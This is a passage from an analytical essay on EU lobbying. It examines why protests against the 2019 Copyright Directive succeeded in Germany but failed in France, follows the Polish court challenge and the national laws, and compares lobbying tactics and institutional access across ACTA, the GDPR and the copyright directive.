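Opponents had one more chance in Parliament on 26 March 2019, when MEPs were due to vote on the negotiated deal as a whole. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Social Democrat, proposed voting on amendments first, including ones that would delete Articles 11 and 13. Her motion lost by 317 votes to 312.

Thirteen MEPs then said they had pressed the wrong button after a late change in the order of votes. According to The Week's *Thirteen European Parliament members accidentally voted the wrong way*, ten had meant to vote for the motion, two against it and one to abstain. The motion would then have passed by ten votes or slightly more. CREATe's *Copyright Directive approved at plenary vote* gives a corrected result of 319 to 314, which doesn't quite match those numbers but also means the motion would have passed. MEPs can correct the record after a vote, but this doesn't change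 the result.

It is harder to say whether Parliament would then have deleted Article 13. EDRi's *Back to the Future* (2022) reports that 55 MEPs who had supported the article in September wanted to remove it by March. If nobody had moved the other way, the vote of 366 to 297 in favour would have become 352 to 311 against. But the count of 55 comes from the campaign itself, and some MEPs might have decided against deletion because it would have reopened talks with the governments two months before a European election.

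Many MEPs who wanted to change the directive didn't want to lose it altogether. Of the 312 who voted to allow amendments, at least 38 did not vote against the final text, since only 274 MEPs did. They could oppose Article 13 and still want fair pay for musicians or easier research, a middle position that the yes-or-no vote on ACTA had not allowed.

Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves copyright reform* reports that most of the EPP and the Social Democrats voted in favour. The Greens, the Left and two right-wing groups mostly voted against, and the Liberals were split. In 2012, by contrast, the Socialists and Liberals had both publicly opposed ACTA.

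### Why protest worked in Germany and failed in France

MEPs were divided as much by country as by party. Over 80% of French MEPs supported the directive, while most German, Austrian, Dutch and Polish MEPs opposed it. To explain this, Kemmerling's *Saving the internet?* (2024) analysed three million tweets and 1,010 newspaper articles from 11 EU countries. He used keyword lists to identify arguments for the directive, such as fair pay, and against it, such as censorship, then tested whether the balance between them changed after each of the platforms' campaigns.

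The campaigns drew attention in every language but did not always help the directive's opponents. After Reddit, Twitch and other platforms displayed protest banners in March 2019, German-speaking MEPs' tweets became significantly more hostile to the directive, while French-speaking MEPs' tweets became more favourable. French newspapers had also moved in the directive's favour after the Wikipedia blackouts of July 2018.

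Kemmerling thinks French audiences were more willing than German ones to believe that big technology firms exploit small artists. In a 2018 survey, 56% of French respondents thought that platforms' existing measures against illegal content were ineffective, compared with 38% of Germans. French newspapers had also published more about technology scandals. French publishing consists largely of small firms, and newspaper publishers there average 17 employees, compared with 236 in Germany. So in France the dispute looked like artists against Google. German protesters could point to Springer and describe the dispute as one big business against another, and they demonstrated outside the company's headquarters.

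The explanation fits France and Germany well, but other countries less so. Polish newspapers were balanced, yet most Polish MEPs voted no, as their government did. German Christian Democrats largely voted yes, despite the biggest protests in Europe and the hashtag #niewiederCDU ("never again CDU"). Germany and Poland had also been centres of the 2012 protests against ACTA, so networks left over from them may also have mattered. Kemmerling says that his study does not fully explain why the directive passed, and that party politics and inside lobbying by copyright holders played a substantial part.

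Protests took place in about 20 countries. But Germany had only 96 of the 751 MEPs, and its large demonstrations put little pressure on MEPs from Spain or Portugal, where newspapers hardly covered the subject. Most of the marches also came very late. The main protests against ACTA took place five months before the final vote, which gave campaigners time to lobby the committees. In 2019 the largest marches took place in the last week, when Parliament was already deciding whether to accept or refuse a finished deal.

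The clearest difference from ACTA is that in 2019 both sides could claim to be protecting ordinary people from a powerful industry. In 2012, business had hardly tried to persuade the public. By 2018, newspapers and musicians were making the case for the directive, and publishers owned many of the papers in which Europeans read about it. Farrand argues that industry loses control once the public is watching, but this doesn't explain what happens when two industries want opposite things. In the directive's case, public attention hurt the foreign industry more, but it also hurt that industry's allies among European citizens.

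### What each side got

The final text gave nobody everything. The European Parliament set out the concessions on the day of the vote, when it was also trying to reassure the protesters:

| Group | Gained | Did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Record companies, film studios, collecting societies | Platforms are liable for uploads and must try to obtain licences | Liability without a way out: platforms escape it if they make their "best efforts" |
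| Press publishers | A two-year right over online use of their articles | A right over links and "very short extracts"; they must also share the income with journalists |
| Google, Facebook | A way to avoid liability, largely with filters they already had | The old rule, under which removing material after a complaint was enough |
| New, small platforms | Lighter duties for up to three years | A permanent exemption |
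| Libraries, researchers | Easier text and data mining, copying to preserve cultural heritage, and use of works no longer on sale | The broad harmonisation of exceptions that C4C had sought |
| Digital-rights groups | Protection for quotation, parody and memes; Wikipedia and GitHub, a site for sharing software, fall outside Article 17 | Deletion of Article 17 |

Publishers received much less than the 20-year right the Commission had proposed. Parliament had wanted five years. Record companies did better. Opponents improved on the proposal by gaining protection for users and getting the explicit demand for filters removed. But they lost the old liability rule, which they cared about most and which would have stayed in force without a directive. Libraries and researchers also benefited, but this mattered less to the protesters.

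EDRi credits the campaign with much of the improvement in the text, and argues that the July defeat led to a version that put users' rights almost level with those of copyright holders. Voss removed the mention of filters only after losing that vote, which supports this view. But some exceptions probably had other causes, such as Germany's interest in its start-ups. Exceptions also did not always end the opposition. Several Wikimedia chapters, which support Wikipedia, joined the March 2019 blackouts even though the text already excluded Wikipedia. Still, the exclusion gave MEPs an answer for constituents who asked whether the directive would destroy the site.

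### Poland's court case and the national laws

On 24 May 2019, Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the rule, arguing that it required platforms to check uploads in advance and so violated freedom of expression. At the hearing in November 2020, even the directive's defenders disagreed about what it meant. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Divergence instead of guidance* (2021), the Commission thought platforms should automatically block only "manifestly infringing" uploads and have a person review the rest. France and Spain accepted broader blocking because users could complain and get their videos restored, so any harm would be "merely temporary".

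The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Poland's challenge to Article 17 on 26 April 2022. It accepted that platforms in practice have to check uploads before publication, and The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the Court saw no valid alternative to automatic filters at the time. The protesters had therefore been right that the directive would require filters, which several politicians had denied. But the Court upheld Article 17 because it found that the law rules out measures that block lawful content on upload and does not require platforms to monitor everything, as its *Judgment in Case C-401/19* (2022) explains.

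The ruling gave campaigners new arguments against national laws. France had said the day after Parliament's vote that it would make content recognition a key part of its law. Germany restricted automatic blocking of uploads that are "presumably authorised", such as apparent quotation or parody. Copyright holders had criticised this as a German *Sonderweg*, or deviant path. In *CJEU upholds Article 17* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2022), Reda and a co-author argued that most national laws fell short of the Court's standard.

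Lawyers disagree about whether Germany's law meets it. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in C-401/19 mean for the national transpositions* (2022) argues that governments may not order general blocking while a complaint is pending, or presume in law that certain small uses are legal. On that reading, Germany's law also has a problem. A filter also needs a workable definition of "manifestly infringing", but the German law only describes cases that don't qualify.

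Most governments avoided the question by copying Article 17 into national law almost word for word. *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2024), from COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, found that most member states had added no specific safeguards to stop platforms from blocking lawful uploads in the first place. Users in those states have to rely on platforms, regulators or judges to apply the Court's limits.

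The Commission is now reviewing the directive. Piracy Monitor's *2026 review of EC's Copyright Directive* reports that media and sports companies want platforms to act faster against infringement, Google objects to heavy-handed rules, and AI companies want new copyright exceptions.

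## Which tactics changed votes or text?

Opponents of the copyright directive lost even though they used most of the tactics that had defeated ACTA and had more people. The same tactic can succeed in one campaign and fail in the next, so it matters under what conditions each one works.

In *Lobbying strategies and success*, De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) compared inside and outside lobbying on 78 EU proposals, using a large media analysis and more than 200 interviews with people who had worked on the proposals. Neither was more successful overall. Outside lobbying succeeded when a group's position had popular support in the media debate and when the group was part of a coalition. Kemmerling cites another result from the article, that among groups without a public campaign, those whose positions had more public support did worse. Public support seems to help only if someone makes legislators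 notice it. However, legislators may already have liked the positions that were popular in the press, in which case the campaigns deserve less credit.

ACTA's opponents met both conditions in 2012. By March 2019 the copyright directive's opponents had lost their coalition, and the French and Italian press leaned against them.

### Defining the problem early

Defining a problem also narrows the solutions. Rights holders used to say that their main threat online was piracy, which pointed to action against people who shared files. In the years before the copyright proposal, they talked instead about the "value gap", their complaint that YouTube paid too little for music. That pointed to making YouTube liable so that it had to buy licences, which the Commission proposed.

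Bridy (2020), in *The Price of Closing the Value Gap*, says the final article was meant to make YouTube pay, although the directive never mentions YouTube. The research repository SSRN lists Bridy as working at Google, so she may not be neutral. But Music Week, a music industry trade magazine, gave much the same account from the other side. When the Commission published its plans, the magazine wrote that the industry had "finally made" the value gap happen, and called the plans a victory for the old music business, though not a resounding one. Agreement between opponents is fairly good evidence that the industry shaped the proposal.

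Rights holders also started lobbying earlier. Julia Reda told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had been involved from the start and spread their lobbying over years, while most of the opposition came near the end. GitHub, for example, realised relatively late that the law might threaten its business.

Pakull et al. report that researchers generally consider lobbying more effective before a proposal than after it. But early lobbying doesn't guarantee success. Business groups dominated the GDPR consultations but not the proposal, and Parliament restored the article that the Commission had dropped after American objections.

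### Ready-made amendments

MEPs have few staff, so a lobbyist who hands them finished wording saves them work. Lobbyists could not change ACTA's text this way because MEPs could not amend it. For the copyright directive, the best records are of meetings, so it is hard to tell who wrote which sentence.

The evidence of copying is very good for the GDPR. The news site The Daily Dot reported that LobbyPlag found 64 passages in amendments identical to text in lobby papers. Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) lists three British MEPs with lobby text in many of their amendments: Malcolm Harbour (25.45%), Sajjad Karim (23.64%) and Giles Chichester (22.73%). The decimals suggest too much precision, since 25.45% could mean 14 amendments out of 55.

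Some wording copied from lobbyists got beyond individual MEPs' amendments and into a committee's adopted opinion. EDRi found text from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce in the consumer protection committee's opinion, the first that any committee adopted on the GDPR. One of the copied passages concerned the definition of pseudonymous data.

Lobbyists had much less success with the final law. The Chamber of Commerce had recommended lower fines, but the maximum went up, and pseudonymised data remained personal data. Horten (2013) warned in *EU privacy lobbying amendments* that counting lobbyists' amendments is only a starting point, and that analysts need to look at the politics behind them.

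### Unlikely partners

When business associations and NGOs ask for the same thing, legislators may conclude that it has broad support. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful on issues that were prominent among lobbyists, but did worse than coalitions of similar groups on less prominent issues.

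Junk argues that when an issue is prominent, policymakers worry more about a backlash and coalition partners have more reason to overcome their differences. Her evidence comes from national politics, and she measures attention among lobbyists, so her findings may not fully apply to EU laws that attract wide public attention.

Based on Junk's findings, the coalition of technology companies, libraries and digital-rights groups that opposed the copyright directive should have done well. It did not, which is partly why Heermann chose the case. For such a coalition to succeed, its partners probably have to look independent of each other, and Copyright for Creativity depended on technology companies' money.

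A more successful mixed coalition opposed the Port directive, which Parliament rejected in 2003 and again in 2006. Crespy and Parks report that parts of the industry joined trade unions against it. Unions and employers often disagree, so it was presumably harder to present one as a front for the other.

Mixed alliances in the other two cases worked for a while. The alliance that demanded the ACTA documents later split over the treaty itself. In the GDPR case, according to Kalyanpur and Newman, the Snowden leaks made foreign companies a burden to their European partners.

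### Emails and marches

MEPs can discount an email that took a minute to send more easily than a voter standing in their office. In 2010, La Quadrature du Net took local activists to see MEPs and urge them to sign the demand for the ACTA documents, and a large majority signed. The mass emails of 2012 may also have influenced the Socialists, though the main evidence is the word of a campaigner, Christian Engström.

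The emails against the copyright directive may have helped defeat the mandate in July 2018, but by September many MEPs regarded them as spam. The office of António Marinho e Pinto, a Portuguese Liberal who supported the directive, told Corporate Europe Observatory that opponents had hacked his social media. The Observatory doubted that the hacking was part of a coordinated lobbying effort, but it can't have helped the opponents' case.

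Street protest takes more effort and gets covered in local newspapers. The clearest evidence that it changed a decision comes from Poland, where Donald Tusk gave up ratifying ACTA within weeks of the first marches.

The effect on MEPs was less direct. Crespy and Parks interviewed three MEPs, six assistants, eight activists and one party official, mostly people who opposed ACTA or helped its opponents work together. One of their examples is Sergei Stanishev, a former Bulgarian prime minister who led the Party of European Socialists. He used the campaign to set himself apart from Bulgaria's president, who supported the treaty, and built opposition within his party before any of Parliament's main groups had come out against the treaty. The protests gave him a domestic political reason to take the position that digital-rights groups wanted.

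Jan Philipp Albrecht, an MEP who campaigned against ACTA before he became rapporteur on the GDPR, told DW that the protests had forced the major parties to choose a side. He did not credit the protests alone, saying that rejection became clear once five committees had found serious flaws in the treaty.

### Framing the issue

Iskander De Bruycker studied 125 EU legislative cases from 2008 to 2010 and found that media attention helped lobbyists only if they could present their position as being in the public interest. This fits both ACTA, where only the opponents of business made that argument, and copyright, where both sides did.

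*How interest groups influence public opinion* (Dür, 2018) tested whether lobbyists are right to worry about who delivers their message. Dür asked 6,826 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom for their views on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a planned trade agreement between the EU and the United States. A control group got only the question. Twelve other groups first read different combinations of an argument and a source. For example, some British respondents read that the Confederation of British Industry expected 150,000 new jobs, and others read a warning from Greenpeace that foreign companies could sue Britain in private tribunals.

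The arguments changed people's views regardless of who made them. An argument about closed-door talks slightly reduced support for TTIP, whether respondents read that it came from Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or simply "opponents". A follow-up question showed that people had noticed the sources, so inattention doesn't explain why the sources had no effect.

Dür then ran a separate experiment in Germany and Spain on the Paris climate agreement, this time telling people only who supported or opposed it. The source again made little difference, except that respondents who read that NGOs such as Friends of the Earth opposed the agreement supported it less than those who read that companies opposed it. An unexpected position seems to be more persuasive, which may be one reason for a company to look for an NGO that agrees with it. However, survey answers given minutes after reading one sentence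 are weak evidence of how Parliament would vote.

Kemmerling found that after YouTube's messages to users in late 2018, the Twitter debate in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian became significantly more hostile to the copyright directive. Tweets by Portuguese-speaking MEPs also became more hostile. Yet most Spanish and Portuguese MEPs voted for the directive, and Italian MEPs split along party lines. He suggests that Spanish MEPs could ignore the campaign because few people in Spain were following it.

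### Discrediting the opponent's backers

If citizens pay so little attention to sources, the "useful idiots" charge about a group's backers probably had its main effect on MEPs, who needed a reason to disregard thousands of emails. Heermann adds that by 2019 the defence of European culture against American companies had become the main argument in Parliament, which left less room to discuss civil rights.

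The directive's supporters made the same charge outside Parliament. Kemmerling found that in French, rights holders were the most frequent users of words about censorship and filters, and that they mostly wrote to rebut or ridicule the directive's opponents. Some shared a claim that many of the protest tweets came from Washington.

Privacy campaigners used a similar tactic on the GDPR when they published the names of MEPs who had copied lobby papers. The press picked up the story, for example in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* (Hastings, 2013), and this probably embarrassed some of those named. But the Snowden leaks came four months later, so we can't tell how much the exposure alone changed. Supporters of ACTA, who had no single company or funder to blame, complained that their opponents were spreading falsehoods, but this did not save the treaty.

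### Delay

Delay helps a side that expects public attention to fade. In early 2012, Rowlands, in *Support for ACTA wanes following mass protests*, attributed the Commission's decision to refer the treaty to the Court of Justice to the public backlash. A few months later, however, the treaty's supporters wanted to wait for the ruling.

The conservatives also tried another way to postpone the vote. According to Iptegrity's *Committees give thumbs down to ACTA despite dirty tricks*, their Amendment 37 would have asked the Commission and governments to clear up the treaty's ambiguities first, so Parliament would have neither accepted nor rejected ACTA. They called this a technical change, but the Dutch Liberal Sophie in 't Veld told them it was not technical at all. This attempt and the later ones all failed, probably because the protests were still recent and everyone could see the purpose.

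Delay worked better in the Council, where the GDPR talks went on for more than a year after Parliament's vote and ended in a softer text. Some governments had real disagreements to settle, so not all of the delay was tactical.

The July 2018 vote on copyright delayed the text by two months. Opponents got the explicit reference to filters removed, a change Voss had not offered before he lost the vote. Supporters used the summer to win back a majority.

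### The tactics side by side

In this table, "shown" means that evidence beyond the participants' own accounts links the tactic to a changed decision or text. "Claimed" means that participants or researchers credit the tactic, or that the timing fits, but other explanations remain possible. Brackets show who used the tactic or what it affected.

| Tactic | ACTA | GDPR | Copyright directive |
|---|---|---|---|
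| Defining the problem early | Claimed (industry) | Claimed (US government) | Shown (record companies) |
| Ready-made amendments | Impossible | Shown (one committee's opinion) | No clear evidence |
| Unlikely partners | Claimed (demand for documents) | Claimed (foreign and local firms, until 2013) | Claimed (July 2018); no effect on the final result |
| Mass contact with MEPs | Claimed (opponents) | Little sign of it | Claimed (July 2018); no effect on the final result |
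| Street protest | Shown (Polish government); claimed (MEPs) | Little sign of it | Claimed (German MEPs, rule for start-ups); no effect on the final result |
| Framing | Claimed (opponents) | Claimed (privacy groups) | Claimed (supporters, above all in France) |
| Discrediting backers | No effect (supporters) | Claimed (privacy groups) | Claimed (supporters) |
| Delay | No effect (supporters) | Claimed (governments) | Shown (opponents, on wording) |

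Most of the entries are "claimed" because each campaign used several tactics at once, often in the same week, so nobody can isolate the effect of a single tactic, such as the emails in the ACTA campaign, on the vote.

### Stopping a text and writing one

Protest is best suited to blocking laws, because a crowd can agree to oppose one, and MEPs need nothing more specific from it in an accept-or-reject vote. People are unlikely to march for "explicit" instead of "unambiguous" consent, though the difference affects millions of people. Someone has to argue for that kind of change in committee and propose the wording.

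Protesters can still change a text that MEPs can amend. In 2004 the Commission proposed a Services directive that would let companies work anywhere in the EU under their home country's rules. Trade unions, left-wing parties and the anti-globalisation group ATTAC feared that this would undercut wages and social standards. After two years of protest, according to Crespy and Parks, Parliament substantially changed the proposal and softened its effects on public services and social standards. The protesters had a single principle to attack, and their campaign included the Social Democrats, who could write and vote for the changes but were later split over the copyright directive.

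Legislators can also remove wording that protesters oppose without changing much of the substance. Voss's second copyright text no longer mentioned filters, but platforms still needed them. A slogan against "upload filters" gave MEPs no alternative rule to vote for.

Lobbying without outside pressure also has limits. Crespy and Parks cite research finding that a coalition for greener and more social public procurement failed largely because it relied too much on lobbying and too little on protest. Environmental and health groups working on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, had neither protest nor enough allies in Parliament to overcome industry's coalitions. These cases support the view that campaigns need both lobbying and outside pressure, but Crespy and Parks chose them to illustrate that view, not to test it.

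Blocking a text is also rare and sometimes temporary. Crespy and Parks count only about a dozen laws that Parliament had rejected since its first direct election in 1979. The Commission reintroduced the Port directive after its first defeat, ignoring compromises that MEPs had negotiated, and opponents had to defeat it again. Campaigners who get their own wording into a law are in a stronger position, because their opponents need a new law to remove it.

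### Do campaigners just pick fights they can win?

If campaigners take on only the fights they expect to win, their successes are weak evidence that their tactics work. This objection is partly right. Kemmerling notes that platforms made relatively little use of outside lobbying against the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, and suggests that they adapt their methods to the issue. They would have had trouble persuading the public that companies should be free to collect more of its data. De Bruycker and Beyers can't fully rule out such selection either, since a group is more likely to go public when it already knows that people agree with it.

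The campaign against ACTA did not look winnable. Dür and Mateo (2014) call the outcome puzzling because a few citizen groups with little money defeated an agreement that business strongly supported and governments had already negotiated. The campaigners started years before anyone could have known about the Polish protests, and they continued after losing the 2010 vote.

The copyright campaign is a counterexample of the opposite kind. Kemmerling thinks platforms should have been able to win the public over, since they give users free music and videos, but they failed. Researchers also prefer to study famous upsets rather than campaigns that few people noticed. The three cases here are famous too, so they probably make outside lobbying look more powerful than it usually is.

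Comparing the same campaign in different countries best answers the objection. The platforms ran their banners in the same week of March 2019 whatever the local mood, and German-speaking and French-speaking MEPs reacted in opposite ways. The platforms hadn't picked only countries where they expected to win, so that can't explain the difference. Existing opinions of technology companies and publishers probably explain it, and the platforms could do little to change those in a few months.

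## How did access to the Commission, the Parliament and the Council matter?

Even a well-run campaign needs an institution that is willing to listen and able to act. Record companies lobbied the Commission on copyright years before most of their opponents noticed the proposal. ACTA's opponents had little contact with the negotiators, but they had allies in Parliament, which could reject the treaty.

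### What each institution needs from lobbyists

The political scientist Pieter Bouwen explains which lobbyists gain access to which EU institutions by treating lobbying as an exchange, in which lobbyists supply information and the institutions give access in return (Bouwen 2002, *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament*).

He distinguishes three kinds of information, which he calls "access goods". Expert knowledge is technical understanding of a market, such as a bank's knowledge of how capital rules work in practice. Information about the "European encompassing interest" covers what a whole industry needs across the EU, and a body like the European Banking Federation can supply it. Information about the "domestic encompassing interest" covers what an industry needs in one country, which a body like the Belgian Bankers Association knows best.

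The Commission drafts laws with few staff, so it most needs expert knowledge. By the time a draft reaches Parliament, most of the technical work is done. MEPs have to judge whether the text suits Europe as a whole, and they also want to know how it would affect their voters. Governments in the Council most need to know what their own country's industries want.

Lobbyists also differ in what they can offer. A large firm knows its market and can answer quickly because its managers don't have to consult members. A European association is slower because it has to reconcile the positions of national associations, which have already reconciled those of their own members, but it can speak for a whole industry. Consultants have no interest of their own to represent and are rarely specialists. Bouwen therefore predicted that large firms would have the best access to the Commission, European associations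 to Parliament, and national associations and "national champions" (large firms with a national strategy) to the Council.

He tested this on financial services in 2000 and 2001, interviewing 27 MEPs or their assistants, 22 Commission officials and 14 of the diplomats who handle financial law for their governments in Brussels. Each ranked four kinds of lobbyist by how useful and regular the contacts were. A ranking of four contains six one-to-one comparisons, so Bouwen could calculate how often each kind beat each of the others and convert the proportions into a scale. The lowest-ranked kind scores 0, and a wider gap means a clearer preference:

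| | Commission | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to have the best access | Individual firms | European associations | National associations and national champions |
| European associations | 2.16 | 1.71 | 0.10 |
| National associations | 1.12 | 1.69 | 1.91 |
| Individual firms | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| Consultants | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction for the Commission was wrong. Fifteen of the 22 officials put European associations first, although critics often called these associations slow and divided. The Commission had formally declared them its preferred partners, which may have influenced the answers. The ranking in Parliament matched the prediction, but European and national associations were almost tied. The Council result fits the theory best, though it depends on diplomats in Brussels knowing who lobbied their colleagues at home.

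### Does the theory apply to citizen groups?

Bouwen studied only business, so his results can't show whether companies get more access than citizen groups. Later research has covered both in the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on drafts. Companies and others with a specific stake hold more places overall, but the balance varies widely between policy areas and depends partly on which side is better able to contest a policy. The Commission seems to want political support as well as technical advice, since Stevens and Willems found that stressing public support worked better than stressing expertise.

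Personal connections matter too. *The Revolving Door and Access to the European Commission* concludes that staff who have moved between public office and lobbying are especially useful to professionalised organisations. Bouwen's theory leaves out these connections, which may help a group get a meeting even when its information is no better than anyone else's.

Dür and colleagues found that business did better where Parliament had little say. They suggest this is because defenders of the existing rules have more reason to outdo their opponents when they need to win over only a few decision-makers, and because citizen groups rely more on elected legislators.

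### Three copyright laws that few people noticed

The three directives behind Farrand's argument about salience are also his evidence for the value of reaching the Commission early.

The Information Society Directive of 2001 set common rules on who may copy and distribute works online. Its origins go back to a 1994 working group led by Commissioner Martin Bangemann, with members from companies such as Volvo, IBM and the publisher Elsevier. The group declared in its report that Europe had a "vested interest" in a high level of protection for intellectual property. The Commission repeated the idea in a consultation paper in 1995, a policy paper in 1996 and its proposal for the directive.

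As early as 1988, the Commission described piracy as a serious problem for copyright industries. Farrand found that all the evidence for this appeared to come from IFPI, the record industry's federation.

Libraries and other users of copyrighted works had fewer staff and less lobbying experience. They expected support from Socialist MEPs, but found them hostile and inclined to treat copyright as too obscure to worry about. Consumer organisations thought copyright was too hard to explain to the public. Industry, meanwhile, persuaded Parliament to make the text stricter.

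The Enforcement Directive of 2004 gave copyright holders stronger legal tools, including a right to information that could make internet providers identify their customers. In 1999 the Commission had held a hearing in Munich with trade associations, companies, lawyers, academics and officials. It later said its consultations had confirmed that piracy was linked to organised crime. Telecoms companies, including BT, Nokia and Telecom Italia, organised against the directive only after the Commission had published it. Researchers who interviewed the participants concluded that this opposition was too small and too late, while IFPI had helped draft the directive from the start.

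The Term Extension Directive of 2011 lengthened protection for sound recordings from 50 to 70 years. A review for the British government had advised against an extension in 2006, so the British record industry said it would continue its campaign in Europe. IFPI asked the Commission for 95 years, and a Commission working paper reproduced a passage of its submission in full. Officials often quote submissions without agreeing with them, so the impact assessment is stronger evidence of influence. It relied heavily on a study that the British record industry had commissioned from PricewaterhouseCoopers. The Commission had also paid the University of Amsterdam for a study, which recommended no change, but mentioned it only in a footnote. The Commission said that the industry's study was the only one to use actual data.

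Farrand thinks Commission officials had to choose between experts, and chose those they already knew, whose advice fitted what the officials had decided to do. He doesn't think they simply obeyed the industry. But some of the Commission's views may have come from elsewhere. It had suggested a link between piracy and organised crime in 1998, before the Munich hearing, and the Information Society Directive also had to meet international obligations. Farrand left out the Council because it is hard to research, so governments may have mattered more than his account suggests.

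The telecoms companies had plenty of money and expertise but still lost to record companies that had got involved earlier. Industry asked for 95 years of protection for recordings and got 70, which was still 20 more than it would have had without the directive.

### The three main cases, stage by stage

| | ACTA | GDPR | Copyright directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the Commission's ear? | Industry supported the treaty, but the best-documented early access was to American negotiators | Business dominated the consultations, but the proposal was closer to civil society; the US government won changes before publication | Record companies and publishers |
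| What did Parliament change? | Endorsed the treaty in 2010, rejected it in 2012 | Stricter consent than the Council wanted, higher fines, an article on foreign authorities | Blocked the text once, then passed one that no longer mentioned filters |
| What did governments restore or remove? | Nothing: they could not overrule Parliament | Consent became "unambiguous" again, and the foreign-authorities article lost its main safeguards | Platforms could escape liability by making their "best efforts", and the publishers' right fell from Parliament's five years to two |

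Companies such as IBM and Time Warner were "cleared advisors" on ACTA, a status the United States gives to private-sector advisers on its own trade policy. This shows how close they were to the US government, not to the Commission. European businesses also had the Commission's support, but it is unclear how much of the text they shaped.

The GDPR fits Bouwen's account of the Council best. Governments kept wording that their own ministries and companies had used since 1995, and made room for national rules. In the final talks on copyright, Germany wanted to protect its start-ups while France defended its publishers and artists, and the compromise reflected both countries' domestic interests. In both cases, an observer could have predicted the changes better by understanding the concerns of a few large governments than by following only Parliament.

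But access to governments doesn't guarantee success. In 2026, national business federations defended a narrower definition of personal data. Bouwen expected lobbyists of this kind to have the best access to the Council, yet the Council kept the old definition.

### Does industry own the Commission, and do citizens own Parliament?

This is a common description of Brussels, and ACTA seems to confirm it. There is also some general reason to believe it, since MEPs, unlike commissioners, have to win elections.

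But the 70 proposals that Dür and colleagues studied contradict the part of the claim about the Commission. On a scale from 0 for the least EU regulation to 100 for the most, the rule that would have applied without a new law stood at 0 on the typical issue. Business stood at 27, the Council at 38, the final law at 50, the Commission at 70, Parliament at 90 and citizen groups at 100. The Commission was therefore closer to citizen groups than to business, and the Council was the closest of the three institutions to business. Commission officials supplied these positions, including their own institution's, so they may have made the Commission look more public-spirited than it was. However, Hildén's comparison of texts points the same way for the GDPR.

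Parliament hasn't consistently sided with citizens either. It endorsed ACTA in 2010, made the Information Society Directive stricter and approved the copyright directive despite the protests. Kergueno and colleagues examined the meetings of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis and Jörgen Warborn, the MEP who led Parliament's work on Omnibus I, the law that cut companies' sustainability duties. They found that large companies and American interests were over-represented in the consultations. Verstl (2026) reports in *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker* that the Commission rejects the criticism.

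Copyright doesn't fit the claim because the Commission supported one industry against another. It heard far more from record companies and publishers than from Google, while the protesters who emailed members of Parliament had Google's trade body as an ally.

The balance also changes with the political agenda. Environmental law was a priority during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president, from 2019 to 2024. The Commission held 2,747 meetings with NGOs in that term, 200 more than under her predecessor, while business meetings fell sharply, according to Brussels Signal's *NGOs gained influence under von der Leyen while companies lost theirs* (2025). The headline equates meetings with influence, but the figures come from Transparency International's database. By 2025 the Commission was concentrating on competitiveness, and the NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' offices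 had fallen from 22% to 16%, according to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026).

Both sides complain about access. Campaign groups say business has captured the Commission, while the conservative EPP has pushed for an investigation into EU funding for NGOs. The EPP Group welcomed the result in *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers’ expense*.

### What lobbyists and officials have to disclose

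The Transparency Register is a public database where organisations that try to influence EU decisions list their goals, interests and lobbying budgets. A 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission made registration a condition for certain kinds of lobbying, but each institution decides which kinds.

The Commission has the strictest rules of the three institutions on meeting lobbyists. Since January 2025, commissioners, their close advisers and all Commission managers may meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and the Commission must disclose the meetings and publish their minutes, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024). The earlier rules did not cover most managers, including the heads of unit whose teams often draft the laws.

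Lobbyists must register to get a long-term entry pass to Parliament or to speak at a committee hearing, but MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists. MEPs and their assistants must now publish scheduled meetings, which don't include chats at receptions. Before Parliament tightened its rules in response to Qatargate, a corruption scandal that broke in 2022, only MEPs with leading roles on a law or a committee had to do so. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025) found that 88 MEPs had declared no meetings in almost a year, and that MEPs often gave the subject only as an "exchange of views".

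The public record of lobbying is thinnest for the Council, the institution that did most to soften the GDPR. Governments may choose whether to apply transparency measures to their permanent representations in Brussels (Secretariat of the Transparency Register, 2025), and EU rules don't cover a minister's meetings in Berlin or Paris.

Even the Commission's records have gaps. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission whether it checks that officials write meaningful minutes. She also wanted officials to again be able to ask lobbyists for permission to disclose their names.

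### Who gets the meetings

The newest counts show business well ahead in access to both the Commission and the Parliament. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU’s ear?*, counted 17,269 registered organisations in April 2026 and 27,523 Commission meetings since December 2024. Just 500 organisations accounted for 47% of those meetings, and 84 of the 100 with the most access represented corporate interests. For the Parliament, *62,684 entries a year* (Manickawasagar, 2026), a study for the climate campaign group Reclaim Finance, covers the year to July 2026.

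| What the count covers | Business | NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations on the register, April 2026 (Kergueno) | 47% | 27% |
| Meetings with commissioners' offices, 2025 (The Good Lobby) | 69% | 16% |
| All published Commission meetings, December 2024 to April 2026 (Kergueno) | not given | 16% |
| MEPs' meetings, August 2025 to July 2026 (Manickawasagar) | 67% | 22% |

As is often said, NGOs have a larger share of meetings in Parliament than in the Commission, but by only six percentage points. Business has a far larger share than NGOs in both. Left-wing MEPs meet more civil society groups and right-wing MEPs meet more companies, so Parliament's average hides large differences between them.

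Changes in the rules on publishing meetings make comparisons over time difficult. If 16% of the Commission's 27,523 meetings involved NGOs, that is about 4,400, well above the 2,747 in the whole previous term. The number rose because many more officials now have to publish their meetings, even though the NGOs' share fell.

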